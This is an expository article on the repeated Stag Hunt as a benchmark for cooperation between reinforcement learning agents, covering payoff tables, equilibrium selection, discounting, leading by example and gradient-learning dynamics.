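# The repeated Stag Hunt as a test of cooperation between reinforcement learning agents

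## The Stag Hunt and agents that learn from reward

The Stag Hunt is a game in which two players each choose Stag or Hare without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate by choosing Stag, they earn the highest payoff, but a player who chooses Stag alone earns the lowest. A player who chooses Hare earns a payoff between these two and doesn't need the partner's cooperation to get it. Philosophers, economists and biologists have used the game for decades to study trust and social convention. Computer scientists now use it to study reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them a numerical reward. They have two agents play the game many times and record whether the pair ends up choosing Stag or Hare.

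### From Rousseau's hunters to a payoff table

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of early humans sets out to catch a deer, and each understands that the hunt will fail unless everyone stays at his post. Then a hare runs past one of the hunters. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it and, once he had caught it, would care little that his companions had lost their deer.

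The philosopher Brian Skyrms did much to popularize the story in recent times with *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). He uses a society in which everyone hunts hare to represent life without a social contract, and one in which everyone hunts stag to represent life with it. Both arrangements are stable once established. The problem is to explain how a population moves from hare to stag when the earliest people to hunt stag will probably go hungry.

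Game theorists simplify the story to two hunters and model it as a normal-form game, meaning a table that lists what each player earns for every combination of choices. Each player chooses an action before learning what the other did. The table below gives the row player's payoff. The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to the other player.

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
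| **Player plays Stag** | R | S |
| **Player plays Hare** | T | P |

The payoff letters are the usual ones for games about cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define them in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, and T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The names suit other games better, since T is not very tempting in the Stag Hunt, but they make it easy to compare games.

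A table of this kind is a Stag Hunt when

R > T ≥ P > S.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) define a generalized Stag Hunt by this ordering in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Because R is greater than T, a player gains nothing by hunting hare when the partner hunts stag, and because P is greater than S, a player gains nothing by hunting stag when the partner hunts hare. The middle inequality, T ≥ P, means that a hare hunter does at least as well when the partner hunts stag as when both hunt hare. In some versions these two payoffs are equal, and in others the lone hare hunter gets a little more, as if he had all the hares to himself.

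### A running example and its three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. A strategy may be a single action or a mixture in which the player picks each action with a fixed probability.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, trained pairs of agents on the game in episodes of 25 rounds. The numbers from here on come from their revised version, *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), published in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Joint Stag pays each player 5 and joint Hare pays each player 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks Stag 60% of the time and Hare otherwise, for an average payoff of 2.6 a round.

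Those figures fix the two remaining payoffs. A player will mix two actions in equilibrium only if both earn the same on average, since otherwise dropping the worse one would be an improvement. So against a partner who plays Stag with probability 0.6, each action must earn 2.6:

- for Stag, 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × S = 2.6, which gives S = −1;
- for Hare, 0.6 × T + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, which gives T = 3.

The full table is then as follows, and it satisfies the required ordering, 5 > 3 ≥ 2 > −1.

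| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Stag** | 5 | −1 |
| **Player plays Hare** | 3 | 2 |

In the original 2024 text, Chatterji and Acar set the reward for joint Stag at 4 and described Hare as giving the same small reward whatever the partner does, but they gave the same 60/40 mixture. That mixture again requires S = −1, because 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2, the reward for Hare. The two tables differ only in that the 2024 table gives one point less to anyone whose partner plays Stag. This lowers the value of cooperating but doesn't change the choice between the two actions, because in both tables Stag is better by 2 against a Stag player and Hare is better by 3 against a Hare player.

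The running example has two equilibria in single actions, Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare, plus a mixed equilibrium. If both players hunt stag, a player who switches to Hare drops from 5 to 3. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to Stag drops from 2 to −1. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria because either player would gain by switching. The stag hunter would go from −1 to 2, and the hare hunter from 3 to 5.

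In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Stag 60% of the time, so the two hunt stag together in 36% of rounds, hunt hare together in 16%, and fail to match in the remaining 48%. Neither player gains or loses by changing, since both actions earn 2.6 against that partner. But if one player drifts to 61% Stag, the other's best reply is to play Stag every time, and if one drifts to 59%, it is to play Hare every time. The mixture therefore matters mainly as the boundary between the other two equilibria. Peysakhovich and Lerer call it extremely unstable and leave it out of their analysis for that reason.

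### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and the Stag threshold

When a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, the definition alone does not predict which one the players will reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), and two of their criteria select different equilibria in the running example.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Each player gets 5 at Stag-Stag, compared with 2.6 at the mixed equilibrium and 2 at Hare-Hare, so Stag-Stag is payoff-dominant. The same is true for any payoff table that meets the Stag Hunt ordering.

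Risk dominance concerns what a player stands to lose by guessing wrong about the partner. Suppose a player believes that the partner will play Stag with probability p. The two actions are then worth, on average,

- Stag: 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1;
- Hare: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Stag is the better reply when 6p − 1 > p + 2, which means when p > 0.6. This value is the Stag threshold, written p*. A player who is less than 60% confident in the partner should hunt hare, even though both players would be better off hunting stag together. The threshold coincides with the mixing probability found above, and has to, because both are defined by the point at which the two actions earn the same. In terms of the general table,

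p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Harsanyi and Selten compared equilibria by multiplying the two players' deviation losses, meaning what each would lose by being the only one to switch actions. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. At Stag-Stag each player would lose 5 − 3 = 2, so the product is 4. At Hare-Hare each would lose 2 − (−1) = 3, so the product is 9 and Hare-Hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, an easier test gives the same result: the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action with probability one half. Against such a partner, Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 2.5. Hare is therefore risk-dominant whenever p* is above one half, and Stag is whenever p* is below it.

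Payoff dominance compares R with P, the payoffs in the two matched outcomes. Risk dominance depends on the gaps R − T and P − S, so the payoffs in the mismatched cells matter as much as those in the matched ones, even though no player receives them at either pure equilibrium. In the running example, raising the payoff for hunting alone from −1 to 0 or the reward for joint Stag from 5 to 6 would lower p* to one half. Increasing either payoff further would make Stag-Stag risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

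A game can be a Stag Hunt without Hare being risk-dominant. This is easy to miss because writers often use "the risk-dominant equilibrium" as another name for Hare-Hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer introduce it that way, but then study a family of games in which joint Stag gives each player 2, Hare always gives 1, and the payoff g for hunting Stag alone varies. Stag is then the better choice when the partner hunts Stag with probability above (1 − g)/(2 − g). This threshold is two thirds at g = −1, where Hare is risk-dominant; one half at g = 0, where neither equilibrium is; and one third at g = 0.5, where Stag is. Two Stag Hunt experiments may therefore differ considerably in difficulty, and the threshold is the first thing to look up in any of them.

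Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, because they thought rational players would see that they both prefer the same equilibrium and would expect each other to act on that preference. This argument applies only to players who can reason about one another, which most of the agents described below cannot do.

### Why this game and not the Prisoner's Dilemma

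Leibo and colleagues compare the Stag Hunt with the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game, Chicken, using a definition that isolates how the games differ. They count a symmetric two-player game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a player a higher reward than mutual defection (R > P), than being the only cooperator (R > S), and than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited (2R > T + S). The fourth condition is that players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with one (T > R). Fear means that defecting against a defector gives a higher reward than being the only one to cooperate (P > S).

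The next table gives their matrices for the three games, along with the running example. The last two columns show each motive as a difference in payoff, so a positive number means the motive is present.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
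| Running example | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

The first and third rows contain the same four numbers. Swapping the 3 and the 4 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt: fear stays exactly as strong, and greed disappears. (This particular Stag Hunt has a threshold of one half, so neither of its equilibria is risk-dominant. The running example is harder on cooperation, since fear outweighs the gain from staying with a stag-hunting partner by 3 to 2.)

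In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so it is the best reply to any partner. An experimenter who sees two agents defect in a single round learns little more than that they respond to their incentives. Any cooperation between them would have to come from something outside the payoff table, such as the prospect of meeting again.

Two agents that settle on Hare each earn 2 when they could have earned 5, and neither could earn more than 5 at the other's expense. The same equilibrium is best for both, so they missed it because they failed to coordinate, not because their interests conflicted. This makes the Stag Hunt a cleaner test of learning than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an experimenter can compare the result with the outcome that gives both agents their highest reward. Chatterji and Acar chose the game for a related reason. They wanted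 to test whether they could steer agents towards one equilibrium, selected in advance, when several were available.

When both agents settle on hunting hare, the pair has failed to cooperate, but neither agent has learned badly. Hare is the best reply to a partner who hunts hare, and an agent that kept hunting stag would earn −1 a round. The players' interests also don't align completely. In the running example, a player who intends to hunt hare earns 3 if the partner hunts stag and only 2 otherwise, so even a hare hunter has a small reason to want the partner to believe that both will hunt stag. That reason disappears with payoffs like Peysakhovich and Lerer's, where hunting hare earns the same whatever the partner does.

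### How the agents learn

The analysis so far assumes that players know the payoff table, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without it. In each round, the agent selects an action and then receives its payoff from the table as a reward. An agent that picks Stag receives 5 in some rounds and −1 in others, depending on the other agent's choice, which it may not have been able to foresee. It has to work out how to act from a long series of these rewards.

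An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, possibly depending on what the agent has observed. In the repeated Stag Hunt, the simplest policy is a single number, the probability of playing Stag. A policy that takes the previous round into account has five such probabilities, one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round and one for the opening round. The agent learns by changing these numbers in response to reward.

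An episode is a fixed series of rounds, after which the interaction restarts. The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the first round, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. At that value, a payoff of 5 ten rounds away still counts for about 4.5. At γ = 0.5 it would count for less than 0.01, and at γ = 0 only the present round's reward would count.

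Most of the agents in this literature are independent learners, which update from their own rewards and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the method reactive training. It is simple and works very well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the method is complicated by the fact that the other agent is also learning.

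In the running example, Stag earns 2 a round on average and Hare earns 2.5 early in training, when the partner still acts more or less at random. If the partner later comes to play Stag 90% of the time, Stag earns 4.4 and Hare 2.9. The ranking of the two actions has reversed, although the payoff table is the same and the agent may not have changed its own behavior. Researchers call this kind of environment non-stationary, and the usual proofs that a single agent will learn the best policy do not cover it. Peysakhovich and Lerer note a weaker result, that if independent learners settle on deterministic policies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, that equilibrium is often Hare-Hare.

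The experiments use two main families of learning method. Q-learning works with estimates of value. For each action a in each situation s, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its current estimate of the return that will follow from taking that action there. After every round it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

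In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 values Stag at 2 and ignores later rounds (γ = 0). One joint hunt raises the estimate to 2.3, and one hunt alone lowers it to 1.7. In a game with many possible situations, a neural network replaces the list of numbers, and the method is called deep Q-learning.

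A Q-learning agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that the other one was better. The common remedy is to act at random in some fraction ε of rounds. Leibo and colleagues began with ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it steadily to 0.1. With two actions, an agent whose estimates already favour Stag will still play Hare with probability ε/2. While ε is above 0.8, it plays Stag less often than the 60% threshold, so the partner's better reply in that round is Hare. Two agents that both rate Stag more highly can therefore still push each other's estimates back towards Hare.

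Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, compares the returns that followed its different actions, and shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises expected return. Actions that turned out better than usual become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The agent doesn't need added random actions, because it already chooses by probability and keeps trying both actions until the probability of one is close to zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, limits how far a single update can move the policy. Chatterji and Acar use two independent PPO learners as their point of comparison in the Stag Hunt.

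### What "cooperative" and "safe" mean here

Chatterji and Acar follow standard usage in calling Stag-Stag the cooperative equilibrium, but cooperation in this sense does not imply generosity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix above, a cooperator gives up a point whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, a player who cares only about its own payoff will still choose Stag if it believes the chance that its partner will do the same is above p*. An agent that learns to cooperate in the Stag Hunt has learned to rely on its partner, or at least to act as if it does, but its rewards are no evidence that it would make a sacrifice for anyone.

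The word "cooperation" can also describe an action, a policy or an outcome, and in a repeated game one of these can be cooperative when another is not. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness properly belongs to policies and may be a matter of degree. Most people would call a policy of playing Stag in 70% of rounds fairly cooperative. But two agents that follow this policy and choose independently will hunt together in only 49% of rounds, and each will earn an average of 3.05 a round out of a possible 5. A report that agents "mostly cooperate" therefore needs careful reading, because the share of Stag choices can be much higher than the share of successful hunts.

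"Safe" is the more misleading term. Peysakhovich and Lerer call Hare the safe action because it yields a decent payoff whatever the partner does. In the running example, Hare guarantees at least 2, while Stag guarantees only −1. But Hare is safe only for the player who chooses it. If the partner hunts stag, the partner gets −1 instead of 5, a loss of 6 points.

Chatterji and Acar also use "safe" in a second sense, nearly the opposite of the first. They work in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent is safe to the extent that it follows rules its designers have written. The rule they wrote to bring about joint Stag classifies hunting hare as unsafe.

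## Theory: what 25 rounds and discounting change

The analysis so far covers a single round. The agents in these experiments play many rounds and learn from a discounted sum of rewards, so an agent might gain by accepting a bad payoff early in exchange for better payoffs later. For agents whose policies ignore earlier rounds, 25 rounds of the Stag Hunt pose the same problem as one. An agent can try to lead its partner to Stag only if the agents can see earlier rounds and their policies respond to them. In that case, at the usual discount factor, the reward it loses by trying is small compared with what it might gain.

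### The protocol and the discount weights

Chatterji and Acar made each episode 25 rounds of a simultaneous-move game with the same payoff table. The agents had to learn to maximise the discounted reward over the whole episode, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Only the players' memories can carry over from one round to the next, so a hunter who goes hungry in round 3 is no weaker in round 4.

With discounting, the 25 rounds have a total weight of

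W = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁴ = (1 − γ²⁵) / (1 − γ) ≈ 22.2.

The last round has a weight of 0.79, compared with 1 for the first. Multiplying a constant payoff per round by W gives the return for an episode:

| What the pair does | Average payoff per round | Total without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Stag | 5 | 125 | 111.1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 2.6 | 65 | 57.8 |
| Always Hare | 2 | 50 | 44.4 |

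Discounting reduces each total by about 11% and does not change their ratios. At γ = 0.99, the end of the episode limits the agents' horizon much more than discounting does, since the weights would add up to 100 if the game never ended. At γ = 0.9, discounting is the tighter limit. The 25 weights add up to only 9.3, and the first ten rounds account for 70% of that, so extending the episode would make little difference.

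### Policies that ignore earlier rounds

Suppose one agent plays Stag with probability p in every round and its partner does so with probability q, and neither reacts to anything that happened before. Averaging over the four cells of the table gives the first agent an expected payoff per round of

u(p, q) = 2 − 3p + q + 5pq.

Raising p changes the payoff at a rate of 5q − 3, which is positive only when q is above the Stag threshold of 0.6.

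The expected return for the episode is W × u(p, q), so raising p changes the return at a rate of W × (5q − 3). W is always positive, so it doesn't affect the sign of this rate, and the Stag threshold p* stays at 0.6 for any number of rounds and any discount factor. The same threshold applies to a Q-learning agent that observes nothing, because its update adds the same estimate of future reward to both actions, which then differ only in the current round's payoff.

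Knowing the round number doesn't help either, as long as the agents still ignore each other's past actions. They face 25 separate one-round games and could settle on different equilibria in different rounds, such as Stag in the odd rounds and Hare in the even ones. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns in which the players always match. Playing Stag in every round is still the best of these for both players.

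The horizon does change the quality of these agents' learning signal. A larger W makes the gradient larger, but Chatterji and Acar used Adam, an optimiser that reduces this effect by rescaling each update according to the size of recent gradients. Noise is a bigger problem. Early in training, when both agents choose at random, Hare is better than Stag by half a point. But the return that follows a first-round choice also includes the rewards from 24 later rounds, which that choice did not affect. Their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. An agent that judged its first action by the full return would need about twenty times as many episodes to detect the half-point difference as one that used only the first reward.

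PPO agents reduce this problem with a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return, so that the agent learns from the difference between the actual and the expected return. How much noise remains depends on how the algorithm combines the critic's estimates with the rewards. A longer episode or a higher γ could thus change how often pairs end up at Stag, because a noisier learner is more likely to cross the threshold by chance, in either direction. The better reply to any given partner would stay the same.

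### Leading by example

Suppose the agents can see earlier actions and both have been hunting hare. If one of them, the leader, plays Stag in the first round of an episode, its partner will still hunt hare in that round, so the leader gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3 points. If the partner is a copier, which plays whatever the leader played in the previous round, both will hunt stag from the second round onwards. The leader then earns 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3 points in each of the remaining 24 rounds. The discount weights of those rounds sum to 21.2, so the total gain is worth about 64 points, compared with the initial loss of 3.

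The leader may not know whether it is facing a copier. Let c be the probability that it is, and suppose that any other partner would keep hunting hare regardless. If the attempt fails, the leader can go back to Hare in the second round and will have lost only 3 points. Leading pays when

c × 3 × 21.2 > 3,

which means when c is above about 0.047. A chance of one in twenty is enough. This is a much weaker requirement than the 60% confidence needed to play Stag in a single round, but it concerns a different event. The Stag threshold is about the partner playing Stag at the same time, while c is about the partner answering afterwards.

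The next table repeats the calculation for other discount factors and for leaders who start later in the episode. Each entry is the minimum probability of a copying partner needed for leading to break even.

| γ | Lead in round 1 | Round 15 | Round 20 | Round 23 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.7% | 10.6% | 20.6% | 50.8% | never pays |
| 0.9 | 12.1% | 17.1% | 27.1% | 58.5% | never pays |
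| 0.7 | 42.9% | 44.1% | 51.5% | 84.0% | never pays |
| 0.5 | never pays | never pays | never pays | never pays | never pays |

At γ = 0.5 the weights of all the later rounds add up to slightly less than 1, so leading loses slightly more points than it gains, even if the partner is certain to copy. At γ = 0.99 leading is worthwhile until round 24, when the one remaining round returns 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 points, less than the 3 points lost by leading.

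The leader loses more points when its partner is slower to join. If the partner joins only after five Stag moves in a row, the leader gives up about 14.7 points for a possible gain of about 52, so leading is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 28%.

The payoffs that matter here also differ from those that set the Stag threshold. With L for the discount weight of the later rounds, leading pays when

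c > (P − S) / [(R − P) × L].

The break-even chance does not depend on T, the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. T matters in a single round because it is the alternative to joining a partner who already hunts stag, but a leader's alternative is to leave both players hunting hare. The break-even chance therefore differs between the two payoff tables that Chatterji and Acar published, even though both have a Stag threshold of 0.6 and so give agents that ignore history the same incentives. Joint Stag pays only 4 in the 2024 table, so a successful leader gains 2 a round instead of 3, and the break-even chance rises from 4.7% to 7.1%.

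These figures describe an agent's incentives when its partner is responsive, but independent learners may have trouble becoming responsive. A newly initialised agent acts roughly at random regardless of its partner's last move, so c starts near zero. An agent will learn to answer Stag with Stag only if a partner who has just hunted stag is likely to do so again. Early in training, neither agent is consistent enough to make this response worth learning for the other.

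Memory can also lower payoffs. Suppose two copiers are hunting stag together and one plays Hare by accident, as exploring agents regularly do. In the next round, that agent copies its partner's Stag while the partner copies its Hare, and they keep swapping roles until the episode ends or another accident occurs. Each alternates between −1 and 3, averaging about 1 a round, which is worse than if both had always hunted hare. With a more forgiving policy, which plays Stag if either player hunted stag in the previous round, both agents would return to Stag in the round after the accident.

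### Why a known last round does not unravel cooperation

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known final round, defecting in that round earns more whatever the other player does, so both players will defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they will defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two rational players with common knowledge of the game's length never cooperate.

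Always Stag is an equilibrium of the repeated Stag Hunt at every episode length and every discount factor, including γ = 0. A player who expects its partner to hunt stag earns 5 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so it needs no future reward to cooperate. This is also true in round 25, so the backward induction argument, which starts from defection in the last round, fails at its first step.

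An approaching end makes it harder to start cooperating, as the table of break-even chances shows. A pair still hunting hare in round 24 has no incentive to try stag, but a pair already hunting stag has an incentive to continue. If trained agents hunted stag for most of an episode and then switched to Hare in the last few rounds, the payoffs alone wouldn't explain the switch, although they would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We would also have to assume that each agent had come to expect the other to switch.

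### Repetition adds equilibria and keeps always Hare

Always playing Hare is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the partner will play Hare in every round whatever the other agent does, playing Stag gives up 3 points each time and doesn't change the partner's behavior. The best reply is therefore to play Hare throughout, and the same is true for the partner. The calculation about leading doesn't contradict this, because it requires some chance that the partner will respond, and in this equilibrium there is none.

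When players can react to past rounds, repetition also creates equilibria that a single round doesn't have. For example, suppose two players, Ann and Bob, follow a plan in which Ann hunts stag and Bob hunts hare in the first round, which gives her −1 and him 3. From the second round on, both hunt stag, unless either departed from the plan in the first round, in which case both hunt hare for the rest of the episode.

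Ann could gain 3 points by hunting hare in the first round, and Bob could gain 2 by hunting stag. Whoever deviated would then lose 3 points in each of the remaining 24 rounds, or about 64 points after discounting, so both stick to the plan. The threat to hunt hare after a deviation is also credible, because hunting hare for the remaining rounds is itself an equilibrium and neither player would gain by abandoning it alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect when its strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, so that no threat depends on a player acting against its own interest.

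The same threat can support a much more lopsided plan. At γ = 0.99, it can make Ann hunt stag alone for the first 11 rounds while Bob collects 3 a round, as long as both hunt stag for the other 14. Her return is 48.3, slightly more than the 44.4 she would get by always hunting hare, and Bob's is 90.2. If she had to hunt stag alone for a twelfth round, she would do better to refuse the plan at the outset.

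Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general result of this kind in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985). It applies to a two-player game if each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round. The running example meets this condition because each player gets 5 at Stag-Stag and 2 at Hare-Hare. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the result doesn't apply to it. If the game is long enough and there is no discounting, subgame-perfect equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In the running example this lowest payoff is 2, because a player can always get at least 2 by hunting hare. At one extreme, Bob averages just over 4 and Ann just over 2, with both hunting stag together in slightly more than half the rounds and Ann hunting it alone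 in the rest.

The theorem establishes which payoffs are possible, but not which ones learning agents will reach. Ann and Bob's plan requires both to know when to switch and what to punish, so two independent learners are unlikely to find it by chance. Always playing Hare is still an equilibrium, even for agents with memory and a long horizon, so we can't conclude that such agents will reach Stag just because they all have much to gain from it.

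*Emergent prosociality in multiagent games through gifting* studies agents that can give part of their reward to one another, where the giver loses what the receiver gains. The paper proves that such gifts add no new pure-strategy equilibria to a game played once, but notes that they may add some when the game is repeated.

### A small doubt about the partner

The always-Hare equilibrium requires each player to be almost certain that the other won't respond to Stag. In a 25-round episode at γ = 0.99, believing there is a 5% chance that the partner is a copier is enough to break the equilibrium. In longer games a smaller chance is enough, such as one in a thousand over 1,001 rounds with no discounting.

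Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin proved a theorem about such doubts in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989). It covers two-player games with common interests, which they define as games where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The running example meets this condition because no other outcome gives either player as much as 5. Each player must also assign a small positive probability to the other using a strategy with bounded recall, which depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds. If the game is repeated often enough, an equilibrium in pure strategies exists, and every such equilibrium gives both players close to the best payoff. In the Stag Hunt, they therefore hunt stag together nearly all the time.

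Memory is limited so that trying Stag can't do permanent damage. A partner with unlimited recall might hold a single surprising action against a player forever, and fear of this could keep a sensible player from trying Stag. If the partner remembers only the last few rounds, it must eventually forget the action.

Aumann and Sorin's conclusion is much more encouraging than Benoit and Krishna's, but the two are compatible because their assumptions differ. Benoit and Krishna's players are certain of each other's strategies, and this certainty sustains always Hare.

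Reinforcement learning agents that observe only the previous round have a recall of one, which fits one of Aumann and Sorin's assumptions well, but they fit the others badly. The theorem assumes that players work out the best plan for the whole game given their doubts about their partner, while an independent learner has no beliefs about its partner's strategy and learns only from its own rewards. Random exploration is a poor substitute for those doubts. An exploring partner sometimes plays Stag, but no more often after seeing Stag than after seeing Hare, so a leader can't prompt it to play Stag by playing Stag first. With only 25 rounds, the running example also requires a 4.7% chance of meeting a copier, whereas 1% would be more than enough in a very long game. The theorem is a good reason to test agents with memory in long episodes, but it doesn't predict that two PPO agents will learn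 to play Stag in short ones.

### A repeated game or a game played repeatedly

Peysakhovich and Lerer avoid most of these complications by using a distinction from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who wrote about "games that are played repeatedly without being repeated games". In a repeated game, the whole series of rounds is one large game, and a strategy can make each action depend on everything that came before. When players merely play a game repeatedly, each strategy covers a single round, and earlier rounds affect the players only through what they have learned from them.

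Peysakhovich and Lerer chose the second kind of setting because conditioning on history can't produce a better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the single round and the best possible outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditioning on history can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which it isn't in a single round.

This is correct, and it justifies their choice for the question they asked, but history can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Leading by example creates no better equilibrium than Stag-Stag, but it lets agents get there from Hare-Hare at little loss of payoff. Agents without access to history can't do this and can influence each other only through learning. If one agent hunts stag more often, its partner may learn over many episodes to do the same. An ordinary independent learner doesn't take this effect into account,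 because it maximises a return that ends with the episode.

### What a paper needs to report

Agents that play 25 rounds with γ = 0.99 could be facing several quite different problems. The problem depends on what the agents observe, whether they know the round number, and how the learning algorithm treats the final round.

The agents' observations matter most, because they determine whether the horizon affects incentives at all. Chatterji and Acar specify the observations for another game in the same paper, a public goods game in which each agent sees the other's previous action. Their description of the repeated Stag Hunt gives the payoffs, the number of rounds and the aim of maximising discounted reward, but not what the agents see. One of their shields, components that adjust an agent's action probabilities according to a rule, does use history in the Stag Hunt. It uses the agent's own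 last 50 actions, equivalent to two full episodes, to check how close the agent is to the 60/40 mixture. That record contains nothing about the partner, so an agent can't use it to copy or lead the partner.

The round number matters because leading is worth much more early than late. An agent that sees past actions but can't tell how much of the episode remains has to use the same policy throughout. If it is equally likely to be in any of the 25 rounds, the break-even chance of a copying partner is about 9%, roughly twice the figure for an agent that knows it is in the first round. It is also unclear from the description of the Stag Hunt experiment whether the agents can see the round number.

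How a learning algorithm treats the final round can matter more than γ. It may treat round 25 as a true end with no reward after it, as the calculations above assume. Or it may treat the episode as a slice of an endless game and add an estimate of future reward to the last payoff. The discount weights then add up to 100 instead of 22.2, and the break-even chance for leading falls to about 1%. If a program marked every round as an end, γ would have no effect, and leading would never be worthwhile, however attentive the partner was. Chatterji and Acar do not specify which treatment they used in their account of the protocol.

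Their experiment also used a single episode length and a single discount factor for the Stag Hunt, so its results can't show the effect of either. In their matrix game, Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the payoff for hunting alone and the weight that agents gave to each other's rewards. These changes affect the Stag threshold but not the horizon.

A direct test would be to train the same agents at γ = 0.99 and at γ = 0, with and without a view of the partner's previous action. For agents that can't see that action, changing γ doesn't change the better reply, so any difference in how often they reach Stag must come from the learning process, most likely from noise. For agents that can see it, γ = 0 removes the whole benefit of leading. If joint Stag were more common at γ = 0.99 only among agents that see the previous action, that would be good evidence that they had learned to use it.

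## Theory: which equilibrium gradient and value learners reach

Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare are both equilibria of the repeated game. Which equilibrium a pair of agents reaches depends on how they learn and on their starting policies, as well as on the payoffs. For the simplest learners, we can calculate exactly which starting policies lead to which equilibrium.

### Two agents following their gradients

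Let x be the probability that the first agent plays Stag and y the probability that the second does, and suppose neither agent reacts to earlier rounds. As the previous section showed, the first agent's expected payoff in the running example then changes with x at a rate of 5y − 3, and the second agent's changes with y at a rate of 5x − 3. A policy gradient learner moves its probability in proportion to this rate. With a learning rate α, each update is

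x ← x + 5α(y − 0.6)

y ← y + 5α(x − 0.6)

and any result below 0 or above 1 is cut off at that limit. For other payoffs, p* replaces 0.6 and (R − T) + (P − S) replaces the 5. An agent's own probability doesn't appear in its own gradient. Its Stag probability rises only when its partner's is above p*, however often it plays Stag itself.

Suppose both agents start at 50%. Stag is then worth 2 on average and Hare 2.5, so both agents shift towards Hare. Each is now less likely to choose Stag, which makes Stag worth less to the other, so the next shift is larger. With α = 0.1, the gap between each agent's Stag probability and 0.6 grows by half at every update. The probabilities run 0.5, 0.45, 0.375, 0.26, 0.09 and 0, so the pair reaches Hare-Hare in five updates.

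### The size of the two basins

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches that equilibrium. If both agents start with a probability of playing Stag above p*, both probabilities rise and the pair reaches Stag-Stag. If both start below p*, the pair reaches Hare-Hare. The case where the agents start on opposite sides of p* is harder.

Adding the two update rules shows that each update multiplies the distance of x + y from 1.2 by 1 + 5α, so the sum moves away from 1.2. Subtracting them shows that each update multiplies the difference x − y by 1 − 5α, so the difference shrinks if the steps are small. The agents therefore become more alike while their average moves away from 0.6, and they end at Stag-Stag if x + y started above 1.2.

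Suppose one agent starts at 90% Stag and the other at 40%, for a sum of 1.3. The first agent falls to about 82% because its partner is below the 60% threshold. Once the partner rises past 60%, both agents converge to Stag. If the second agent had started at 20%, the sum would have been 1.1 and both would have converged to Hare. Cutting probabilities off at 0 and 1 doesn't affect this. While the agents are on opposite sides of the threshold, the higher one falls and the lower one rises, so neither can reach 0 or 1 before the outcome is decided.

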